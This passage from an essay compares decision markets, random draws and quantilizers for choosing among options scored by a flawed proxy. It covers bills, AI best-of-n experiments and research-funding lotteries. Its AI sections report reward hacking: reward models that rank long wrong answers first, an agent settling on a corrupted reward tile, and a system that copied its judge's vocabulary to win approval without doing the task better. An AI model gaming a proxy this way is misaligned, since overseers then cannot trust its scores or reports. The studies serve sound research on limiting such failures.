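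In this case the manager ends up with the worse developer. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example, in which a company chooses between solar and wind power. An honest expert expects to earn nothing, but one who falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit earns money by steering the company into solar, which the expert believes will probably lose money.

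### Dividing by the probability of choice

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the manager choose at random and adjust the payments. Let s be the payment for a forecast about an option in an ordinary prediction market, where the outcome always becomes known, and let d be the probability that the manager picks that option. The manager pays s/d if the option is picked and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is d × s/d = s, so it no longer depends on how likely the manager is to pick the option.

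Suppose the manager commits to hiring the developer with the better forecast 98 percent of the time and the other one 2 percent of the time. If the expert's correction to A's forecast would earn $10 in an ordinary market, it now earns 50 times as much, $500, in the 2 percent of cases where A gets the job, or $10 on average. Falsely lowering B's forecast would make A the favorite, but the correction would then pay $10.20 with a probability of 98 percent, which also averages $10. The lie therefore adds nothing to the expert's expected earnings on A. It also loses money on average in B's market, because bets there still have a 2 percent chance of being settled, at 50 times the stakes.

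They also prove that honest forecasts are guaranteed only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose a rule gives developer A no chance, and two experts disagree only about how likely A would be to finish on time. One thinks the probability is 20 percent and the other thinks it is 90 percent. Since A never gets the job, their payments can't depend on which of them is right, and any given report has the same expected payment for both. No payment rule can then make 20 percent the best report for one and 90 percent the best report for the other.

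The guarantee applies to experts who maximize their expected payment and consider one report at a time. An expert who trades repeatedly may still mislead the others early and profit by correcting them later. The proof also assumes that experts don't care which option wins, but a bill's sponsors will care.

Learning software doesn't always learn to misreport when misreporting is profitable. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated a market that always took the best-looking option. A single artificial forecaster sometimes learned to report accurately and sometimes to underreport selectively, depending on its starting values.

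### What the guarantee costs

When an option has a small chance of being chosen, the multiplier is large, so the organizer needs a large budget. An organizer that could owe $1,000 on an option in an ordinary market could owe $50,000 if the option has a 2 percent chance and $1 million if it has a 0.1 percent chance. The worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a rule for setting the probabilities. Each option's probability must be at least the largest ordinary payment it might require divided by the budget, and the favorite also gets whatever probability is left over. Suppose the largest payment is $1,000 for each of 100 bills. With a budget of $1 million, every bill needs a chance of at least 0.1 percent, and the favorite ends up with 90.1 percent. The smallest workable budget is $100,000, at which every bill needs 1 percent and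 the government would have to choose completely at random.

The multiplier also applies to traders' losses, so a bad forecast can cost them far more than in an ordinary market. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design contracts that pay one dollar divided by the probability that the option is chosen. A contract on an option with a 2 percent chance might cost 30 cents and pay $50 if the government picks the option and the predicted outcome occurs. There are no refunds, so a trader usually loses the 30 cents but can never lose more. The organizer cannot know in advance the most it could lose, because traders may buy any number of contracts. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take over this risk, which would let the organizer use smaller probabilities.

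The decision maker must also keep its commitment to follow the draw. A manager who has learned from the market which developer is faster has a strong reason to ignore a draw that picks the slower one. Chen and colleagues call such a commitment "simply not credible behavior" and think a more believable mechanism is probably necessary before anyone can use decision markets in practice. A government could make the commitment more believable by holding the draw in public under a law that binds it to the result.

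An institution that only wants to know the best option doesn't have to choose at random. Chen and colleagues (2014) show that a payment rule can lead a single expert to recommend the option the decision maker would like best, such as the one with the highest expected value. But the rule gives the expert no such incentive to report honestly on the other options. According to a later result by Oesterheld and Conitzer, summarized in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), only the expected utility of the recommended option can be learned reliably in this way. This is not enough for a government that wants to draw at random from its ten best bills, because it also needs to know which the other nine are.

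### Hanson's random rejections

Randomness can also correct the bias in the relief-bill example. Hanson once imagined a decision maker who rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to decide. If bets count only in that case, their prices show the effect of the decision, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the economy. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), describes the same idea with a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker can choose however it likes, including by following the prices. On 20, the bets count and a coin decides. For the relief bill, pass contracts would then trade at $97 and fail contracts at $95, which is the correct difference.

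Deciding by coin will sometimes mean adopting a policy that everyone expects to do harm. Hanson thinks that leaving out a good change now and then does much less harm than making a bad one, so he suggests that a futarchy reject at random about 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise accept. If prices alone decide and a bill is almost certain to pass, nearly the only way it can fail is by this random rejection. A rejection then gives no information about the economy, so the price of the fail contract is a good estimate of the index without the bill. Hanson acknowledges that the price of the pass contract could still be biased.

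Random rejection has much less effect if officials decide using their own information. If the ministry in the example had to drop 5 percent of the bills it wanted to pass, the price of the fail contract would fall only from $98 to about $97.70, because most rejections would still be the ministry's choice. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on a random decision, and in this example they would. A fail contract that paid only after a random rejection would be worth $92, or $2 less than the pass contract, and that difference is the bill's true effect.

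### Money tied up in bets that rarely count

If a bet rarely counts, traders have little reason to make it. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong post, defends a design in which bets count only 0.1 percent of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by what it would indicate.) To attract traders who would work for a $10,000 subsidy in an ordinary market, the organizer would offer $10 million and get it back the 99.9 percent of the time that bets don't count. The post estimates that an insurer could cover the $10 million subsidy for about $10,010.

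Readers objected that traders would also have to tie up money that could be earning interest in treasury bills. At 5 percent interest, $1,000 earns about $2 in two weeks and $50 in a year. To make up for the interest lost in a two-week wait for the draw, a trader whose bet has a 5 percent chance of counting must expect to gain about $40 when it does count. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the required gain is about $2,000. With a year's wait, the figures are $1,000 and $50,000, and hardly any pricing error is large enough to yield that on a $1,000 stake. So the organizer should hold the draw soon after trading closes and avoid very small probabilities. Another reader suggested running 1,000 markets at once and announcing that exactly one will count, so that traders can use the same money in all of them.

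The other dispute is about manipulation. Suppose a contractor will earn $1 million if a bill passes, and officials follow the prices whenever the bets don't count. If the bets count 0.1 percent of the time, the contractor could risk almost $1 billion on overpriced contracts and still come out ahead on average. At 5 percent, it could risk about $19 million. The post argues that stakes should rise in proportion as the chance that the bets count falls, so that others can expect to earn as much as usual by betting against the contractor. Chen and colleagues use the same scaling, and it does restore the expected cost of manipulation. But at 0.1 percent, it works only if honest traders can raise 1,000 times the usual money or find someone to insure them.

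A 5 percent chance is therefore much more practical than 0.1 percent. Neither lets the government act on the forecasts every time.

### A draw among bills that clear a forecast bar

Suppose a government opens a market for each of its 100 bills and sets the quality bar at a forecast gain of one point. Twenty bills meet it, and the government draws one at random. Each has a 5 percent chance of being drawn, so the organizer pays 20 times the ordinary amount on bets about the drawn bill.

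Every bill in the pool has an equal chance of being chosen. Traders who expect a bill to stay in the pool therefore do best by forecasting honestly, and a sponsor gains nothing by raising the forecast for a bill already in the pool from 1.5 points to 3.

A sponsor may still try to get a proposal into the pool by buying contracts. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a research forum for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, considers organizations that accept a proposal if their token would be worth at least 2 percent more with it than without it. A consultant asks one such organization for $1 million for work it doesn't need. Pass contracts are really worth 98 cents, and the consultant has to keep their price at $1.02 by buying all that other traders sell. If those traders sell 10 million contracts, the consultant overpays by $400,000 to gain $1 million. If the proposal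 fails, the organizer refunds the bets.

A draw on its own wouldn't stop this. With a 5 percent chance of winning, the consultant's expected gain falls to $50,000, but the expected loss on the contracts also falls, to $20,000. If the organizer scales all bets by 20, the expected loss returns to $400,000, and the scheme no longer pays. This assumes that other traders will still sell 10 million contracts when the stakes are 20 times as high. If they sell fewer, the consultant's expected loss is smaller.

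The same post describes a subtler design that scaling doesn't prevent. A sponsor proposes a $600,000 advertising campaign that will be worth $1.2 million if a large exchange joins, which has a 20 percent chance, and $100,000 if not. On average, it loses $280,000. The sponsor times the proposal so that the exchange answers during trading. Good news makes the campaign more likely to pass, so the pass contract pays mostly when the exchange has joined, and its price can clear the bar despite the expected loss. To correct this, the organizer would have to count bets only when the decision to run the campaign is made purely at random. A draw restricted to proposals above the bar doesn't do that, because entry still depends on the price.

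Other proposals pass because the proposer makes rejection worse, as when a supplier threatens to withdraw its services unless it gets an overpriced contract. A draw makes such a threat harder to sustain, since the supplier would lose 19 times out of 20 even if its proposal qualified. According to the post, the organization still needs reviewers who can refuse abusive proposals before trading starts, although these reviewers could let their own bad proposals through. They would also be needed to merge duplicate entries.

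A bill below the bar has no chance of being adopted, so Chen and colleagues' theorem rules out any guarantee of honest forecasts for it. The bar can also distort forecasts for bills in the pool. Suppose a trader thinks that a bill with a forecast gain of 1.2 points would add only 0.2. The trader can profit by selling until the forecast reaches 1.01. Selling further would push the bill out of the pool and cancel the trader's bets, so the forecast stays at 1.01. This error would do no damage if the market always adopted the top bill, but an equal draw gives this nearly worthless bill the same chance as the best one.

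The government could fix this by reserving 5 percent of the draw for the 80 bills below the bar. Each would then have about a 0.06 percent chance of being drawn, and bets on it would pay 1,600 times the ordinary amount. But one time in twenty the government would adopt a bill with a poor forecast, perhaps one that traders expect to lower the index. It can strike out the bills it would never accept, as long as it does so before trading starts.

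Dynomight proposed something close to this in 2022 for a blogger deciding which appeals from banned commenters to read. Traders forecast whether the blogger would reinstate each commenter after reading the appeal. The blogger reads every appeal with a forecast above 25 percent and uses a ten-sided die to pick one in ten of the others to read. Bets on those others are ten times as large. The blogger holds no lottery among the appeals above 25 percent because there is time to read them all, whereas a government choosing among rival bills can adopt only one.

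### Honest forecasts of an incomplete index

The reasons for randomness in Chen and colleagues' theorem and Hanson's proposal don't apply to the aquifer bill, because traders already forecast its effect on the index correctly. More accurate forecasts could even make matters worse by identifying more reliably which bill gains the most from what the index omits.

The table compares five rules for the 100 bills, with the aquifer bill in first place and 20 bills above the bar.

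| Rule | Chance that the aquifer bill passes | Chance of each bill below the bar | Can payments guarantee honest forecasts for every bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the top bill | 100% | 0 | No |
| Adopt the top bill, but reject it at random 5% of the time | 95% | 0 | No |
| Chen and colleagues' rule with a budget of $1 million | 90.1% | 0.1% | Yes |
| Equal draw among the 20 bills above the bar | 5% | 0 | No |
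| The same draw, with 5% reserved for the other bills | 4.75% | 0.06% | Yes |

To keep forecasts honest, a rule must give even the lowest-ranked bills some chance of being chosen, however small. Protecting against the aquifer bill also requires keeping the highest-ranked bill's chance low. A rule can easily meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Chen and colleagues' rule gives the highest-ranked bill as much probability as the budget allows, which is nearly the opposite of what a quantilizer does. Only the last rule in the table meets both conditions, but it also most often passes over a top bill that is as good as its forecast.

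### Markets that have used a draw

Researchers have run a decision market with random choice, but to select experiments to repeat rather than policies. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published experiments would give the same result if repeated. The traders knew that the organizers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. Each of those 17 had about a 12 percent chance of being drawn, and the organizers scaled up the payments accordingly. An earlier proposal in *Replication Markets* (2020) would have given every study the same chance, such as 5 percent, whatever its price.

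The forecasts were informative. Ten of the 12 highest-priced experiments replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced ones and neither of the two drawn at random. Because there were only 26 experiments, Holzmeister and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and they note that a simple poll might be an attractive, cheaper alternative. The study had no comparison market without random picks, so it doesn't show whether those picks made traders more honest. The random picks also came from the middle of the ranking, with the top 12 certain to be chosen, whereas a lottery among approved bills would draw from the top.

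## Experiments on selecting less hard by an imperfect score

To test whether a lottery protects against a flawed score, researchers need options whose score and true value are both known. Institutions rarely know both. Goldberg and colleagues, for example, could compare lottery designs on real peer reviews, but nobody knew which papers were best. Testing is easier with AI language models, because a model can write thousands of answers to a math problem and a program can check each one. Researchers who study these models have measured how true quality changes as selection by a flawed score gets stronger, and some have compared weighted draws with taking the top answer. The direct tests of quantilizers come from simple games.

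### How quality falls as selection gets stronger

The usual procedure is best-of-n, in which the system samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger n means stronger selection. Jermyn described this as a simple way to quantilize a text generator. The scores come from a second model, called a reward model, which developers typically train on people's choices between pairs of answers.

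Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer questions with known solutions and raised n from 1 to 512. On grade-school math problems, the share of correct answers peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. On hard reasoning tasks outside mathematics, it peaked at 17.3 percent and fell to 1.7 percent. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers with many steps, whether or not they were right. For one problem about laundry, the answer it ranked first out of 1,000 was a long derivation that arrived at 50 pounds, when the correct answer was 100.

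In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Strong selection by a flawed proxy is therefore not always harmful.

They also ran a test in which they controlled where the proxy went wrong. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true score for all but the highest-scoring ones. Among those, they reversed the relation, so a higher proxy score meant lower true quality. As n increased, true quality under best-of-n first rose and then fell. When the reversed group is only the top 5 percent of responses, the best of ten responses is in it about 40 percent of the time, and the best of 50 about 92 percent of the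 time.

A softer form of selection avoided most of the damage. In "soft best-of-n", the system still writes n answers but picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be drawn. A parameter λ controls how much the score matters. An answer scoring 0.9 is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0.6 if λ is 5, and about 400 times as likely if λ is 20. With the best λ, and with the proxy wrong only in its top 5 percent, soft best-of-n gave answers about 10 percent better than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

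A second experiment used proxies whose errors arose in training rather than by design. A language model wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and an established reward model supplied the "true" scores. Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller models on the reward model's preferences to serve as proxies, in some cases after corrupting a quarter of the labels. With some proxies, true quality rose and then fell as selection became stronger, and the weighted draw kept it near its peak. With others, the proxy conflicted with the true score throughout, and not selecting at all worked best.

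Stopping at a smaller n also prevented the fall. This resembles the German funding line's draw before assessment, since the system examines fewer randomly generated candidates and takes the best. The benefit came from weaker selection, and a random final choice was only one way to achieve that. For both remedies, Khalaf and colleagues needed some true scores to find the right n or λ. They suggest calibrating once with a better but more expensive judge.

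### When caution costs more than it saves

Weak selection makes too little use of a good score. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on how many answers score close to the maximum. They call the scores heavy-tailed if many do and light-tailed if few do. The thick tails in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work instead describe errors, meaning how far scores depart from true value. In Hsu and colleagues' model, the share of answers within a distance u of the top score is u^(1/κ), where a larger κ means a heavier tail. If scores run from 0 to 1, about 32 percent of answers score above 0.9 when κ is 2, and 1 percent do when κ is one half.

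Hsu and colleagues' analysis supports strong selection when the tail is light, because a cautious rule will mostly return ordinary answers and miss the rare good ones. It supports caution when the tail is heavy, because high scores are then plentiful and stronger selection adds little to the average score while making the choice more dependent on the reward model's errors.

They tested this with three language models, four reward models and three sets of math and multiple-choice questions, with n up to 1,024. As n grew, best-of-n and a draw with exponential weights, like Khalaf and colleagues' soft version, typically improved at first and then got worse. A more cautious draw, which made each answer's chance proportional to its score, avoided this decline but soon stopped improving. If scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, this draw can't make any answer more than twice as likely as before,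 however large n is.

Hsu and colleagues' rule, Best-of-Tails, estimates κ separately for each question and shifts between these two kinds of weights. It reached higher accuracy than the cautious draw and avoided the later decline. All three weighted rules choose at random, so their results differ because of the weights. A draw that strongly favors the top scores can fail in much the same way as the top-ranked rule.

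Yu and colleagues tried a remedy that involved no random draw. They trained a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they used its error to measure how unusual each answer was and subtracted a penalty based on it from the score. With this penalty, the wrong laundry answer fell from first place to 996th.

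| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 79.3%, falling to 71.5% | 82.6%, falling to 81.1% | 81.3%, falling to 80.3% |
| Competition math | 11.5%, falling to 8.5% | 12.3%, falling to 10.1% | 13.6%, falling to 11.9% |
| Hard reasoning | 17.3%, falling to 1.7% | 18.5%, falling to 11.0% | 22.9%, falling to 22.1% |

Each cell gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at n = 512. The penalty helped on all three sets, although Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on the grade-school problems. On the two harder sets, the best rule was to ignore the reward model's score and take the most ordinary answer. The penalty worked partly by favoring answers in the expected format, which correct answers to such problems usually follow, whereas a policy may be unusual because it is better.

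Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend plain best-of-n. They measure success by the win rate, which is how often the selected answer is truly better than an ordinary answer from the same model. They prove that best-of-n with the right n is optimal by this measure if the reward model usually picks the better of two ordinary answers. They also point out that in earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly either performed better than a more complicated cautious rule or needed fewer samples.

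But the win rate doesn't measure how much worse a losing answer is. In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 100, the proposal worth −900 loses the same comparisons as a proposal worth zero would. The result therefore doesn't cover the kind of loss that a quantilizer limits.

Best-of-n can still fail under Sriraman and Block's assumptions if n is too large. To prevent this, they penalize a rule for any probability it gives an answer above M times that answer's ordinary probability. They prove that with the right penalty, performance no longer falls as n grows. A q-quantilizer with q = 1/M would never incur this penalty, because it never raises an answer's probability above that limit.

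### A draw above a bar, compared with best-of-n

None of these experiments tested an equal-chance draw among answers above a quality bar, though it would be easy to do. A comment on *Explained simply* describes sampling N answers and picking one at random from the top few percent. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence for using a bar. It reports that judges rated more than 90 percent of the answers above a certain reward score harmless, and argues that clearing such a threshold is enough. A draw above that bar could still return a harmful answer almost one time in ten, which would be far too often for a choice among policies.

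*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example that can be used to compare an equal draw with best-of-n. It lists five possible outputs and gives each one's frequency, true value and score. Half of all attempts produce an output worth nothing, 30 percent produce one worth 0.5, and 16 percent produce the best one, worth 0.9. The remaining 4 percent produce one of two outputs, worth only 0.4 and 0.1, that get the two highest scores. Wahi also considers a second proxy, which gives its highest score to the worthless output.

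Wahi calculates the results for best-of-n and for exponential weights but doesn't include a quantilizer. The same five outputs give the following averages.

| Rule | True value when overrated outputs are rare | True value when the overrated output is common |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best of 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Best of 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Equal draw from the top 4% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
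| Equal draw from the top eighth | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Equal draw from the top fifth | 0.79 | 0.00 |

When the overrated outputs are rare, best-of-n does best at n = 8, where it reaches 0.68. A draw from the top eighth has the same limit on selection pressure and reaches 0.73. About one time in six, none of the eight attempts in best-of-8 meets the draw's cutoff, so it returns an output the draw would have excluded. The best exponential weights reach 0.67.

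These results favor the equal draw partly because the example suits it. The top fifth consists of the two overrated outputs and the best output, which is four times as common as the overrated ones combined. With a bar at the top 4 percent, the pool contains only the overrated outputs, and the draw does little better than no selection. With the second proxy, a draw from the top half or less always returns the worthless output. Any selection by that score does harm, whether or not the last step is random.

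### Direct tests of quantilizers

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested quantilizers on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four good tiles gave a reward of 0.9 per step. A "corrupt" tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. The quantilizing agent explored the grid, picked a tile at random from those whose displayed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. Everitt and colleagues compared this agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions bring the most reward, and with a "softmax" version that chooses actions at random, weighted by their learned value.

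The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Draw, bar at 0.2 | Draw, bar at 0.5 | Draw, bar at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did better in every case, especially with several good tiles. Their results varied widely between runs because each run settled on a single tile. With four good tiles and a bar at 0.8, the average was 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.32, roughly what we would expect if most runs earned close to 0.9 and the rest close to nothing.

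With one good tile, that tile and the corrupt tile clear all three bars and the empty tiles clear none, so an even draw would earn 0.45 on average at every bar. Oddly, the measured averages were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. The simulated agent didn't draw evenly between the two tiles, and it favored the corrupt one more strongly as the bar rose. This test therefore supports quantilizing much more strongly with two or four good tiles than with one.

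Softmax did badly even though it also chooses at random. Everitt and colleagues explain this with an example in which one action leads to a good state and many lead to a corrupt one. Choosing at random among the actions usually ends in the corrupt state, while choosing at random between the two states ends there only half the time. Sponsors can exploit the same weakness in a lottery by submitting ten versions of one bill.

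Everitt and colleagues also say that choosing at random would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. Random choice helps when the errors lie exactly where the agent would otherwise go, as with the corrupt tile and the aquifer bill.

Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human players in three games. In the first, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, while the true goal was to reach the finish quickly. In the second, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true goal was to keep going and cover distance. In the third, a pinball game, the player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball, which Carey counted as a loss.

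The number of recorded human games ranged from 380 for pinball to 3,835 for the robot. Each quantilizer imitated only the top-scoring share of these games. Carey compared the quantilizers with a program that imitated all the games, which corresponds to drawing from the whole base distribution, and with one that maximized the score.

The quantilizers beat the score-maximizing program in all three games. But only the strictest one in the robot game, which imitated the top 1 percent, clearly improved on imitating everyone. In the car and pinball games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of the quantilizer theorem, so having the theorem's guarantee didn't lead to better results. The comparison therefore supports avoiding the maximum more strongly than it supports selecting by a flawed score at all. Carey ran each quantilizer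 only five times, and the programs only approximated the intended draw.

### What carries over to a few dozen policies

The failure in Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic test can occur with a list of only a few dozen bills. Suppose 5 percent of submitted bills are badly overrated and get the highest forecasts. A list of 30 bills then has a 79 percent chance of including at least one such bill, in which case the top-ranked rule adopts it. A random draw from the top ten adopts an overrated bill 15 percent of the time. If only one bill in 1,000 is overrated in this way, the top-ranked rule adopts one about 3 percent of the time, and the loss from adopting it would have to be very large to justify passing over the best forecast in all the other cases.

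A government can't use the language-model tests to estimate how large such a loss might be, because a wrong answer to a math problem loses one point, however wrong it is. The tests also average over many questions, whereas a government that draws once gets a single outcome, like one run on Everitt and colleagues' grid.

A government also can't tune the draw as the researchers did, because it doesn't know the true value of its bills, so it would have to choose the cutoff in advance. In Wahi's example with rare overrated outputs, as in the earlier worked example, making the pool too wide loses less true value than making it too narrow. Drawing from any top share between 10 and 30 percent gives a true value of at least 0.68, and drawing from the top 50 percent still gives 0.62, but drawing from the top 4 percent gives 0.36.

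Adjusting the bar to the shape of the scores isn't practical with so few options. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of the tail can be unreliable with fewer than 50 options. The number of top scores it uses is about the square root of the number of options, so for 30 bills it would depend on only the five highest forecasts.

A penalty for unusual bills is easier to imagine. Reviewers could mark down the forecast of any bill that works in a way no earlier policy did. If past policies had all left the aquifer alone, the aquifer bill would probably no longer rank first. The penalty would also count against a good reform that nobody had tried, and a government has far fewer past policies for comparison than Yu and colleagues had ordinary answers.

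In most of these experiments, the options were produced without regard to the score, whereas sponsors write bills with the forecast in mind. Wahi describes an AI system in commercial use whose instructions were automatically revised using another model's judgments. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. If many sponsors do something similar, the comparison moves toward the last column of Wahi's example.

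The draw can also fail when different bills get their high forecasts from the same gap in the index. Everitt and colleagues found that drawing among an agent's high-reward plans doesn't help if most of them get their reward from the same state, and the reward there is corrupted. Their general quantilizer therefore draws among plans that get their reward from different states. A government could similarly group its ten best bills by what raises their forecasts. If six of them depend on pumping more water and the other four each work in a different way, an equal draw among bills picks a water bill 60 percent of the time. Drawing one of the five groups first, and then a bill within it, cuts that to 20 percent.

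## What research funders' lotteries have shown

Research funders have drawn lots among proposals since 2013, when the Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding one of its grants by lottery. Their records show whether the top-scoring proposals have to enter the draw, and give some idea of how much quality a funder loses by not following its ranking.

### Which proposals enter the draw

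New Zealand's Explorer Grants scheme is close to a quantilizer. Reviewers short-list applications, and the council draws the winners from the short list. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, adopted the same system in 2022 for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000. Every application that meets its quality threshold goes into the draw. For 2025–26, it announced 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19 percent. Funding the top 19 percent in a strict ranking would give a selection pressure of about 5. If half of the applications met the threshold, the draw would have a selection pressure of only 2.

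The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, used both a jury and a lottery to select projects in Experiment!, a program for unconventional research that ran until 2021. The foundation told applicants that it would draw 15 to 20 winners by lottery, the same number as the jury picked and from the same pool, and would not tell winners which method had selected them, according to guidance quoted in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026).

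1000 Ideas, the Austrian Science Fund's program for high-risk research, works in much the same way. Two members of the fund's board score each anonymous proposal from 1 to 5. An international jury then assesses the most promising ones, decides which are worth funding, and names its favorites. The fund accepts the favorites and draws sealed letters to choose a similar number of winners from the other fundable proposals. From 2020 to 2025 it funded 107 of 1,135 applications. A favorite is certain of a grant, which is a selection pressure of nearly 11.

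The Swiss National Science Foundation also funds the clearly strongest proposals outright and draws lots only among those near the funding line. *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from CoARA, a coalition of research organizations, describes the general pattern as funding all the "musts" and drawing among the "shoulds". A quantilizer would instead be most careful with the musts, which these funders accept without a draw.

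The jury's favorites in 1000 Ideas may also be its riskiest proposals. Vingre and colleagues asked applicants whether their idea was risky, with a significant chance of failure. Of the 30 respondents who had won outright, 57 percent strongly agreed, compared with 46 percent of the 39 whose proposals had gone into the lottery and 40 percent of the 219 rejected before it. These groups are small. Letting favorites skip the lottery does little harm, because a failure is only a project costing less than €190,000 that doesn't work.

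Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one program a "golden ticket", a vote that guarantees funding for one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of the same idea. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested it on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Wang ranked the papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for the panel's average and the number of reviewers. When this ranking was used to choose a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted that year, the chosen papers did about as well in citations as papers drawn at random from all those rejected. One reviewer's unusual enthusiasm therefore seems a poor reason to exempt a proposal from a lottery.

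The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education limits selection pressure more than the Austrian bypass does, because it draws lots before any review. In 2024 it received 5,792 eligible outlines, drew 500 of them for review and funded 152. Each outline, however good, had an 8.6 percent chance of reaching the reviewers. The selection pressure was therefore at most 500/152, or 3.3, compared with 5,792/152, or 38, under a strict ranking of all the outlines.

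### Winners and losers in New Zealand

A lottery among short-listed applicants is also a randomized experiment on the effect of funding. In *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) wrote that they looked forward to the New Zealand results and strongly suspected that going without funding would hurt researchers' productivity.

Eight years later, *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) reported results for 88 short-listed researchers, followed for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants may have cut publications by a third or raised them by almost 40 percent. The citation ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.43. Philip Clarke, one of the study's researchers, told HERC, the Oxford health economics center where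 he works, that the results were inconclusive but that the study was an important proof of concept.

The experiment doesn't test whether a draw picks better or worse projects than a ranking, because everyone in it had passed the same review and the council chose all the winners by lot. If 88 people are too few to show whether a grant makes any difference, a funder will need many more to tell whether one way of choosing winners works better than another.

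### What the Austrian evaluation found

Vingre and colleagues' evaluation of 1000 Ideas is the most detailed study of any of these programs. *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre's summary for a research-policy newsletter, reports that the lottery made funding depend less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novelty, such as earlier work that combined distant fields.

The figures behind this finding are odd. Outside the lottery, applicants whose past citations were one standard deviation above average were only 0.2 percentage points less likely to win. In the lottery, they were 16 points less likely. Applicants with unusually interdisciplinary records were 2 points less likely to win outside the lottery and 10.5 points more likely to win in it.

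But a draw of sealed letters can't favor interdisciplinary applicants or disfavor well-cited ones. If the draw was fair, these patterns come from luck among a few entrants, or from differences between years. A lottery can at most stop a jury's preferences from affecting the last step, which would bring both relations to zero. Vingre and colleagues call the results "indicative" because so few proposals reached the draw.

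They also found that citation results varied more among projects funded by 1000 Ideas than among those funded by the Austrian fund's main program. After they removed average trends and stable differences between researchers, the standard deviation was 3.01 for 1000 Ideas and 2.45 for the main program. They interpret this as a sign that 1000 Ideas accepts risk. However, among unsuccessful applicants, the standard deviation was also higher for 1000 Ideas, at 2.97 compared with 2.52 for the main program. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is almost as large as the difference between the funded groups. Most of the extra variation probably comes from who applies to a program for daring ideas. The comparison also combines the jury's favorites with the lottery's winners, so it can't isolate the effect of the draw.

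According to Vingre's summary, around a quarter of awardees missed their original aims. In the full evaluation, 21 percent of 56 respondents said they had missed them, and another 45 percent said their projects were still running. Among those who could already tell, about 12 of 31, or nearly two in five, had missed their aims. Many said they had learned something useful anyway. Winning a grant had no clear effect on average citations, though winners' later work became slightly more interdisciplinary than that of unsuccessful applicants.

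The Austrian fund (FWF) has responded that it will keep 1000 Ideas as a separate program, with "the possibility of partial randomization", if its budget for 2027 to 2029 allows.

### Who applies, and how much work it takes

When the German foundation switched to a lottery, the share of women rose among both applicants and winners. Luebber and colleagues compared one round without a lottery with two that had one.

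| Round | Rule | Women among applicants | Women among winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First come, first served, then review | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| 2023 | Lottery, then review | 44.7% | 46.6% |
| 2024 | Lottery, then review | 45.1% | 47.4% |

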